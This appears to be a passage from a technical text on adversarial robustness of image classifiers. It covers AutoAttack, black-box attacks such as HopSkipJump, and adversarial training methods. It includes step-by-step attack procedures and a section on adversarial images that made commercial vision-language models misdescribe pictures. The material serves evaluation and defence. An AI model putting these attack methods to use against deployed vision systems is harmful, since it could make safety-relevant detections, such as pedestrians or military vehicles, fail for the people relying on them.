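By 2020, researchers were testing defences with PGD settings they had chosen themselves, and many of the published robustness figures were too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, which requires no tuning. It combines two versions of an improved PGD, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

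The improved method, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step size of twice the budget (16/255 for a budget of 8/255), which is the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks whether to reduce the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Large steps explore the allowed range, and smaller ones can then reach a peak that a fixed step would keep jumping over. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 models.

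One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy, and so shares the weakness that defensive distillation exposed. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid it, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose that the correct class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 9 and 2. The DLR is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 2) = −0.3. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the model's answers don't change and the DLR is still −0.3, but the probability of the correct class rises from about 95% to a number that the computer can't distinguish from 1. The cross-entropy gradient disappears, while the DLR gradient still shows the way.

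AutoAttack runs a targeted attack, with a slightly different formula, separately against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. This keeps the search from being limited to one wrong class when another is easier to reach. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, targeting each class in turn lowered robust accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29%.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), by the same two researchers, introduced FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary). Like the Carlini and Wagner attack, FAB looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image and moves towards it. FAB sometimes works where PGD fails because of masked gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed even where they are useless.

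Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, show why one attack isn't enough to test a defence. The first defence is the hardened network from Mądry and colleagues. Atzmon, Pang and Xiao, each with colleagues, published the other three in 2019 and 2020. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
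|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy loss would have called Pang's defence nearly perfect, although it has no robustness at this perturbation budget. Against Xiao's defence, FAB didn't fool the network on any extra images, and Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than either version of Auto-PGD.

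AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail, because one success is enough to show that the classifier can be fooled on that image. Different attacks can succeed on different images, so robust accuracy under all four can be lower than under the strongest single attack, as it is for Xiao's defence.

AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random parts. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of its attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model. AutoAttack is only a minimum test, so a good score is a reason to continue testing, ideally with an adaptive attack designed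 for the specific defence.

### Cheaper and stronger tests since 2025

The nine targeted runs take most of the time in Auto-PGD. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) nearly matches them with a single run. This run starts with cross-entropy, briefly pushes each image away from an unpromising class, and then switches to the DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 network it measured 67.44% robust accuracy in 275 seconds, while the nine targeted runs measured 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. The gap was at most 0.7 points in all twelve of the paper's comparisons. The single run is therefore accurate enough for frequent checks during training, with the full test saved for the end. All the networks tested were robust, so the results don't show that the single run would expose a defence that hides its gradients.

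Minimum-norm attacks have also come back into use as an alternative to AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several of them into ensembles that use a fixed 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. They chose the combination on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. On those 13 models, at the usual ℓ∞ perturbation budgets, AutoAttack used from 192 queries per image for a model with no robustness to 6,691 for one of the most robust. The number varies because AutoAttack runs no further attacks on an image once one of them has fooled the model.

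At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, even with the fewest queries. With 12,000 queries, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet model they lowered it to 15.5%, compared with AutoAttack's 20.3%. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack is therefore still a sound choice for the common ℓ∞ settings, but it can overestimate robust accuracy by several points under ℓ2.

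Scionis and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places. Changing the norm matters even more. A network by Gowal and colleagues was the most robust of the 20 against ℓ∞ attacks, with 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 12 is enough to turn a dozen values from black to full brightness. At that budget, the same network's robust accuracy was only 7.8%. If an attacker might change a few pixels a lot instead of all of them slightly, the defender needs to test for that directly.

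Using a fixed number of queries also lets a tester reject a weak candidate early. More queries can only lower a model's measured robustness, so if a new model already looks worse after 4,000 queries than the current one does after 12,000, there is no point in continuing. But the ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they aren't a fair test of defences that obscure gradients. A tester still needs a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack for those.

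### Attacks without the weights

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the standard attack for someone who can see a model's scores but not its internals. At each step it picks a square at a random position and changes the pixels in it by the maximum amount allowed. It keeps the change only if the scores show that the loss has risen. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search moves from coarse changes to fine ones (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ method.

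AutoAttack runs Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. At that setting, Square Attack fooled the hardened network from Mądry and colleagues on about four fifths of the images on which the full set of attacks succeeded. It barely reduced the accuracy of the hardened network that Eykholt and colleagues tested, but that result probably depends a good deal on the attack's settings. Keeping a hardened model secret won't reliably protect it from someone who can send it thousands of queries.

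HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) presented in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, needs only the label. It works at the boundary between two classes, where even a tiny change can switch the answer:

1. Add random noise to the image until the label changes.
2. Search between the noisy image and the original for the point where the label switches. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.
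3. Submit many copies of that boundary image, each with a tiny random change. Average the changes that leave the label wrong, together with the reverse of those that make it correct again. The result approximates the gradient.
4. Take a step in that direction, search back towards the original image, and repeat with a smaller perturbation each time.

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, it also beat two of its predecessors against several defences on MNIST when all three had the same number of queries. Hiding the scores therefore slows an attack but doesn't prevent it. However, the third step produces a burst of nearly identical images, a pattern that query monitoring is designed to detect.

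Knowledge of how photographs look can shorten the search for an adversarial image. Brunner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, presents a label-only attack that favours smooth, low-frequency patterns over pixel-by-pixel noise. The attack concentrates on selected regions of the image and is guided by the gradients of a substitute model. Brunner used it to make pedestrians disappear from the results of image services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Clarifai. Many of the defences in the thesis did not protect against the attack, though a few gave a real benefit.

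For an attacker who can't query the target at all and has to rely on transfer, the choice of substitute model makes a great difference. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, PGD with 7 steps produced these results:

| Where the attacker computed the gradients | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| The target itself | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, hardened in the same way | 64.2% |
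| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, so images from the ordinary copy had almost no effect. A tester who tried only that substitute would wrongly conclude that transfer attacks are harmless. Images from a hardened substitute have more than half the effect of an attack with full access. For such tests, Carlini and Wagner suggest raising κ in their attack, which forces the target class to win by a wide margin on the substitute and makes the image more likely to fool another model.

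Black-box attacks are also a useful check on white-box ones. An attacker with the weights can do everything an outsider can, so if Square Attack or a transferred image succeeds where PGD failed, the gradients were misleading and the PGD result overstates the model's robustness.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used such a combination in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* to test an unusual network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators. Because the units start in random states, they used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaged 20 gradients for each step. They also used PGD with five restarts and between 10 and 100 steps, Square Attack, and attack images transferred from a substitute network. Under the randomised AutoAttack, the network kept 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without training on attacked images. That figure is remarkably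 high, but it is still an upper bound, and a mechanism this unusual needs attacks designed for it.

### Fooling vision-language models

Transfer attacks also work on vision-language models, which can describe images in words. Such a model usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model, which writes text from the embedding. If an attacker changes the pixels until the embedding resembles that of a different picture, the language model will tend to describe that other picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used this method to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

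Some attacks also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), GPT-4o described an altered picture of a monkey as a baseball player about to pitch, Gemini 2.0 described a box as a person launching a kite, and Claude 3.5 reported a cat sitting near a window. The attack also outperformed two earlier ones after JPEG compression and after colour-depth reduction, so re-saving uploaded pictures is not a dependable defence. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) shows similar mistakes by Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

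These examples show that the attacks can work on commercial systems, but not how often they do, and the companies have since released newer models. The changes to the images aren't always invisible. In the last of these papers, some of the models' descriptions of altered images mention a painterly texture or a swirling, dream-like filter, so the models had detected signs of the alteration even while getting the content wrong.

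Many developers build on an encoder that anyone can download. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* points out that an attacker can prepare adversarial images using the public copy and use them against any system built on the same encoder. Keeping the rest of the system secret doesn't prevent this, so a developer who uses a public encoder should run white-box attacks on the encoder itself.

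## Adversarial training on a small budget

Adversarial training has produced the quickest measured gains in robustness. At every step, it generates new attacked versions of the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues took days to train a CIFAR-10 network this way in 2017. It can now take minutes, but networks trained with the fastest versions sometimes lose nearly all their robustness partway through training, and the usual training metrics don't show the loss.

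### Attacking the model during training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues added an attacker to the problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation δ that most raises the loss on image x, as an attacker would. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over all images x and their labels y. If the loss stayed low for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution.

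The training loop works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and their labels, commonly 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD to raise the loss on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update the weights to lower it.
5. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

Adversarial training has to restart the attack each time it uses an image because the network's weights keep changing, and a perturbation that caused a misclassification earlier in training may no longer do so.

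The fourth step treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that a weight update that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks aren't smooth enough for the theorem to apply strictly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

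Robust classification also needs a larger network. The boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole region of allowed changes around each image, so it must be more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, they gave the same answer for every image, even though the same networks could learn the task from ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

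"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a network trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by about eight points from 95.2%, but robust accuracy rose from practically zero with ordinary training to 45.8% against 20-step PGD and about 44% against AutoAttack.

The drawback of adversarial training was the amount of computation it required. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as a weight update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimated that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With seven steps, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 400,000 forward and backward passes instead of 50,000. Their seven-step training took 5,418 minutes, about 90 hours,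 compared with 780 minutes for ordinary training of the same type of network. On ImageNet, two earlier projects had needed 53 and 128 data-centre GPUs.

### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues saved most of this time with a method called free training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Backpropagation can compute the gradients for the weights and the image together with almost no extra computation, but standard adversarial training uses only one of them per pass.

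Each image gets only one attack step per visit, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row to build up a stronger perturbation. It divides the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m to keep the total work constant. The perturbation left over from one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, free training took 785 minutes and produced a network with 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% robust accuracy at 8/255, under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. The seven-step method scored 87.25% and 45.53% on the same tests. Lowering m to 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.45%, but robust accuracy was only 33.92% under a single run of 20-step PGD.

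For ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used free training to train a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, in under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. With an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet, the network had 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under 100-step PGD. At 4/255, free training reached 31.8% robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training with two PGD steps reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long.

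Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to harden networks for a study of how well attacks made on hardened models transfer to other models.

### One step from a random start

Training against the fast gradient sign method takes even less computation because it needs only one attack step. Researchers had largely dismissed this idea because the resulting networks resisted only that one-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a small change made it work. They started each attack at a random point within the perturbation budget instead of at the original image, took one step of 10/255, and clipped the result to the budget of 8/255. An epoch then takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, whatever the perturbation budget.

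They combined this with two general ways to speed up training. A cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and then falls back, reduces the number of epochs needed. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many calculations with numbers stored in fewer bits, which recent GPUs process faster.

The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All times are for a single RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU. The faster versions were tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

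| Training method | Original code | With both speed-ups |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| One step, random start | – | 6.3 minutes |

Most of the reduction in training time to the headline six minutes came from the speed-ups and from using a smaller network than the one in the original code. Together, these cut seven-step training from more than three days to under 18 minutes. Replacing the seven steps with one then made training about 2.8 times faster.

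Longer training also favours the stronger attack. The one-step method reached 46.06% robust accuracy after 30 epochs, which took 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD reached 50.69% after 40 epochs, which took 69 minutes, and its clean accuracy was only about a point lower. A defender who can train a small model for an hour has little reason to use the simplest one-step method, except to test ideas quickly.

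The savings matter more on ImageNet. On one machine with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours. They started with small versions of the images and moved to larger ones later. These are their results, again under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Method | ℓ∞ budget | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2/255 | 12.1 | 60.90% | 43.43% |
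| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 52.2 | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| One step | 4/255 | 12.1 | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 52.2 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

One-step training reached nearly the same robust accuracy in less than a quarter of the time, but it lost another 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy.

Wong and colleagues tested whether training with such a weak attack makes a network robust or merely hides the adversarial examples from PGD. They used MNIST networks small enough for formal verification. At a budget of 0.1, the one-step network was provably correct on 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%, so the robustness of these small networks was real. Exact checks were too slow for their CIFAR-10 models.

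### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while clean accuracy holds up and accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even rises. A training program that runs only the one-step attack will therefore report high accuracy despite the failure.

Wong and colleagues deliberately caused the failure in two ways. Starting the attack from the original image instead of a random point produced a network with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Keeping the random start but increasing the step to 16/255 also gave 0% robust accuracy, with 86.05% clean accuracy. In both cases the training attack changes most pixel values by exactly the full budget. The network can learn to classify those images correctly without becoming robust to smaller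 changes, because it rarely trains on them.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The loss had become so curved around each image that the larger step jumped over the perturbations that would have fooled the network.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights at short intervals. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. A repeat with finer measurements showed that most of the fall happened over 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

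Pan then gradually changed the network's weights from a robust set to a collapsed one. Along the way, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy dropped by about three quarters. Since the training loss is nearly the same for both sets of weights, minimising it does little to bring back the robust ones.

#### How to catch it

The basic check is to attack some images with PGD at the end of every epoch. Wong and colleagues used a five-step attack on one batch of training images. However, a very short attack can miss a collapse. After one collapse, Pan found that robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, even though ten-step PGD broke the network.

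A safer routine is to run ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. This takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes, a tenth as many as a one-step epoch on CIFAR-10. With robust accuracy near 45%, the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points, so a fall of ten points or more is unlikely to be chance. In Pan's runs that didn't collapse, robust accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points.

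Even this check can miss a loss of robustness. One of Pan's networks still scored well under ten-step PGD on the validation images after it had lost its robustness on the test images. A defender should therefore run AutoAttack on the finished model, whatever the curves looked like during training.

#### What to do about it

The simplest remedy is to stop training and go back to the last good checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, this gave 38.86% robust accuracy for the run without a random start and 40.38% for the run with too large a step. But both networks had only about 71% clean accuracy because their training was cut short. Starting again with a smaller step or a more stable method is usually better.

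Pan tried to repair the run instead. Many training programs already keep a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the current weights. In Pan's main example, the average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan therefore replaces the current weights with the average whenever robust accuracy on the validation images drops more than eight points below its best.

The result is sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one run, a limit of eight points triggered the reset at the first bad epoch, and the finished network scored 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a limit of ten points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and the finished network scored 7.94%.

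Pan combined the resets with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about an hour each. The method did not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, where the weight average drifted along with the weights.

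This evidence is promising but limited, since only one of the four protected runs triggered a reset. Pan calculates that four successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

### Better one-step methods

Teymourian and colleagues found a warning sign that takes almost no extra computation. One-step training runs backpropagation twice, first at the random starting point to make the attack, then on the attacked image to update the weights. Extending the second pass back to the pixels gives another image gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two image gradients is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear between the two points, and falls towards 0 as the loss becomes more curved. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under the one-step attack and accuracy under PGD.

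SORA, their training method, uses the same two gradients to choose the size of the attack step. It measures how much of the original gradient's push remains at the attacked image and keeps a running average, v, which is 1 when the loss is perfectly linear. The largest step allowed is then

α = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 16/255

When v is 0, the limit is about 5/255, and when v is 0.5, it is 0.04, or about 10/255. Above a v of roughly 0.68, the limit stays at its maximum. Each pixel value then changes by a random amount between zero and the limit, which gives the network more varied attacks to learn from.

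On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the adjustment made little difference there. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images of tissue. These are AutoAttack results at 8/255 for the same type of network:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step training | 36.54% | 0.42% |
| N-FGSM, which starts from stronger noise | 74.86% | 1.90% |
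| AAER, which penalises abnormal attacked images | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |

N-FGSM and AAER do reasonably well on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues ran them with the best settings from earlier papers, then searched for better ones. For the methods that had failed with those settings, either no setting worked well on PathMNIST or the one that did made the method much worse elsewhere. A defender whose images look nothing like those in CIFAR-10 should therefore treat a good published score as a reason to try a method, and run the PGD check from the first epoch.

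Published methods are difficult to compare because researchers use different networks, schedules and amounts of data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained 21 methods with the same networks and 100 epochs each, without extra data. Plain random-start training, the method from Wong and colleagues, averaged 43.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs. With that much variation, one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. ELLE varied even more, averaging 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points.

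The best newer methods are more consistent across datasets. LIET, published in 2025, reduces the information about the correct label that one-step attacks can carry into training. It averaged 49.99% on CIFAR-10 and remained effective on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet. NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet, about half LIET's score there.

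Pan and Yao's results also show how much a score depends on the attack used for testing. LIET scored 55.97% under 50-step PGD, six points more than under AutoAttack. Wong and colleagues also used PGD to measure the 45% they reported in 2020, so that figure isn't directly comparable with today's AutoAttack scores.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training with many attack steps leads to robust overfitting, which develops over many epochs. After a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on new ones.

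Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found the effect on several datasets. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the error rate on attacked CIFAR-10 test images was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and rose from then on. Ordinary training often benefits from continuing well past such a point, so a network trained adversarially on a standard schedule can lose robustness it had already gained.

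Early stopping is the main remedy for overfitting in adversarial training. The defender sets some training images aside, measures robust accuracy on them after every epoch, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images instead would make the final accuracy figure too optimistic. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the set-aside images closely tracked robust accuracy on the test images, so a checkpoint chosen on the set-aside images is nearly as good as one chosen on the test images.

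The same measurement detects both kinds of overfitting, but each needs a different response. A slow decline means that the best checkpoint is probably ready to use. A sudden fall to nearly zero means that the one-step attack no longer works for training, and an early checkpoint may be only half trained.

Averaging the weights during training also improves robustness. After each update, the program sets the average to 99.95% of its old value plus 0.05% of the new weights. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. It added about a minute to a run of nearly two hours.

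### TRADES and its trade-off parameter

The standard method trains only on attacked images and gives the defender no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which adds that control. TRADES separates two kinds of robust error. In the first, the model misclassifies the unaltered image. In the second, it classifies that image correctly, but an allowed perturbation changes the answer. If a network has 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, the first kind accounts for 15 percentage points of its 50% robust error and the second for 35.

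TRADES has one term in its loss for each kind:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. This second term doesn't use the correct label. It pushes the boundaries between classes away from the images, and β sets its weight.

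Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy is about 0.11 and the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.23. With β = 1, the divergence term is about twice as large as the cross-entropy. With β = 6, a common setting, it is about 1.36, and training mainly makes the two predictions agree. A lower β usually preserves more clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

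Attacks on the factory camera described earlier are unlikely and ordinary mistakes are expensive, so a low value would make sense if the company hardened the model at all. The upload filter might justify a higher one. In practice, a team can choose by training with two or three values and comparing clean and robust accuracy on the set-aside images.

TRADES won the final round of a public robustness contest at the NeurIPS 2018 machine-learning conference. It doesn't save time, because the second term of its loss still needs a multi-step attack on every batch. It also suffers from robust overfitting. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, it reaches its published robust error of about 43% on CIFAR-10 only if training stops early.

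### Starting from a trained model

A team with its own images and classes rarely has to start from random weights. It can download a robust model, for example from the RobustBench leaderboard, replace the last layer with one for the new classes, and continue training on its own images at a low learning rate. This training should still include adversarial examples, because a network fine-tuned only on clean images can relearn the fragile patterns that its original training suppressed.

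Adversarial fine-tuning can take little computing time. Training on 10,000 photographs for ten epochs with seven PGD steps takes 10,000 × 10 × 8 = 800,000 forward and backward passes, since each photograph needs seven passes for the attack and one for the weight update in every epoch. In the slowest phase of their ImageNet training, Wong and colleagues made about 2.6 million passes in 96 minutes on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. At that rate, the fine-tuning would take about half an hour on the same machine, or two hours on a single card.

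The downloaded model must suit the threat model. A model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 can't be expected to resist larger ℓ2 changes or a printed patch. The team should also measure the fine-tuned model's robust accuracy on their own images, because the leaderboard score was measured on a different task.

Similar methods work for CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP classifies a picture by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding closest to the picture's. Many vision-language models rely on public image encoders, including CLIP's.

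TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes the image encoder on labelled images. The attack moves each image's embedding away from the correct caption, and training moves it back towards that caption. This suits a system that classifies with captions, but it can shift the embeddings in ways that make them less usable by a language model trained on the original ones.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids labels and captions altogether. It minimises

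max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy in training. The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the old one gave the clean picture. A developer can therefore put it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only two passes through ImageNet, a tiny fraction of CLIP's original training. They used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, so their encoders should not be expected to withstand much larger changes.

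### Gain against training time

Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the fairest comparison of training time and robustness for small images. The table shows averages over three runs of 100 epochs with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, where ordinarily trained networks score almost zero. The times are for CIFAR-10 and are longer than the 2020 figures mainly because the 2020 runs used far fewer epochs.

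LIET is a good method to try first because it gives nearly all the robustness of the best PGD training in well under half the time. FGSM-RS-CS, a one-step method designed to make training converge more smoothly, is even faster but loses a little over a point of robustness. PGD with averaged weights is the safer choice when two hours of computing is acceptable, because training with multi-step attacks is much less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

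| Method | Minutes | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 33 | 69.17% | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| One step, random start | 32 | 77.66% | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| Free training | 33 | 75.20% | 44.34% | 21.76% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 30 | 80.54% | 48.64% | 26.20% |
| LIET | 43 | 80.68% | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| NuAT | 49 | 80.98% | 50.10% | 14.41% |
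| PGD | 116 | 85.35% | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 117 | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% |

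## Raising robustness further, and what it costs

With two hours of PGD training and averaged weights, a small network reaches about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75%. Most of the difference comes from training larger networks on more images, which takes far more computation. Both networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks do, so a defender has to weigh that lost accuracy against the attacks they expect.

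### More training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a large network trained on it is prone to robust overfitting. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added about half a million similar photographs from the web, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. Wrong labels do limited harm, because much of the network's task is to give an image and its attacked version the same answer, which it can learn without correct labels. According to leaderboard rows reproduced in *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the network had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was about 15 points higher than that of the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues.

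Data augmentation adds variety with less effort, by cropping, flipping or combining existing images. It works best with weight averaging, which on its own added about six points to PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard entry from March 2021, used both methods and a million artificial images to reach 64.58% with no photographs beyond CIFAR-10's own.

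The next large gain came from better artificial images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced an older diffusion model with a newer one that makes more realistic pictures in about 20 steps. Robust accuracy reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous best, and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, 8.03 points above the previous best. The new networks also beat earlier ones trained with extra photographs.

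Generated images also help small networks. *Initial Query* lists a network about the same size as Pan and Yao's that reached 58.50% after training with 100 million generated images, about eight points above the best result in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

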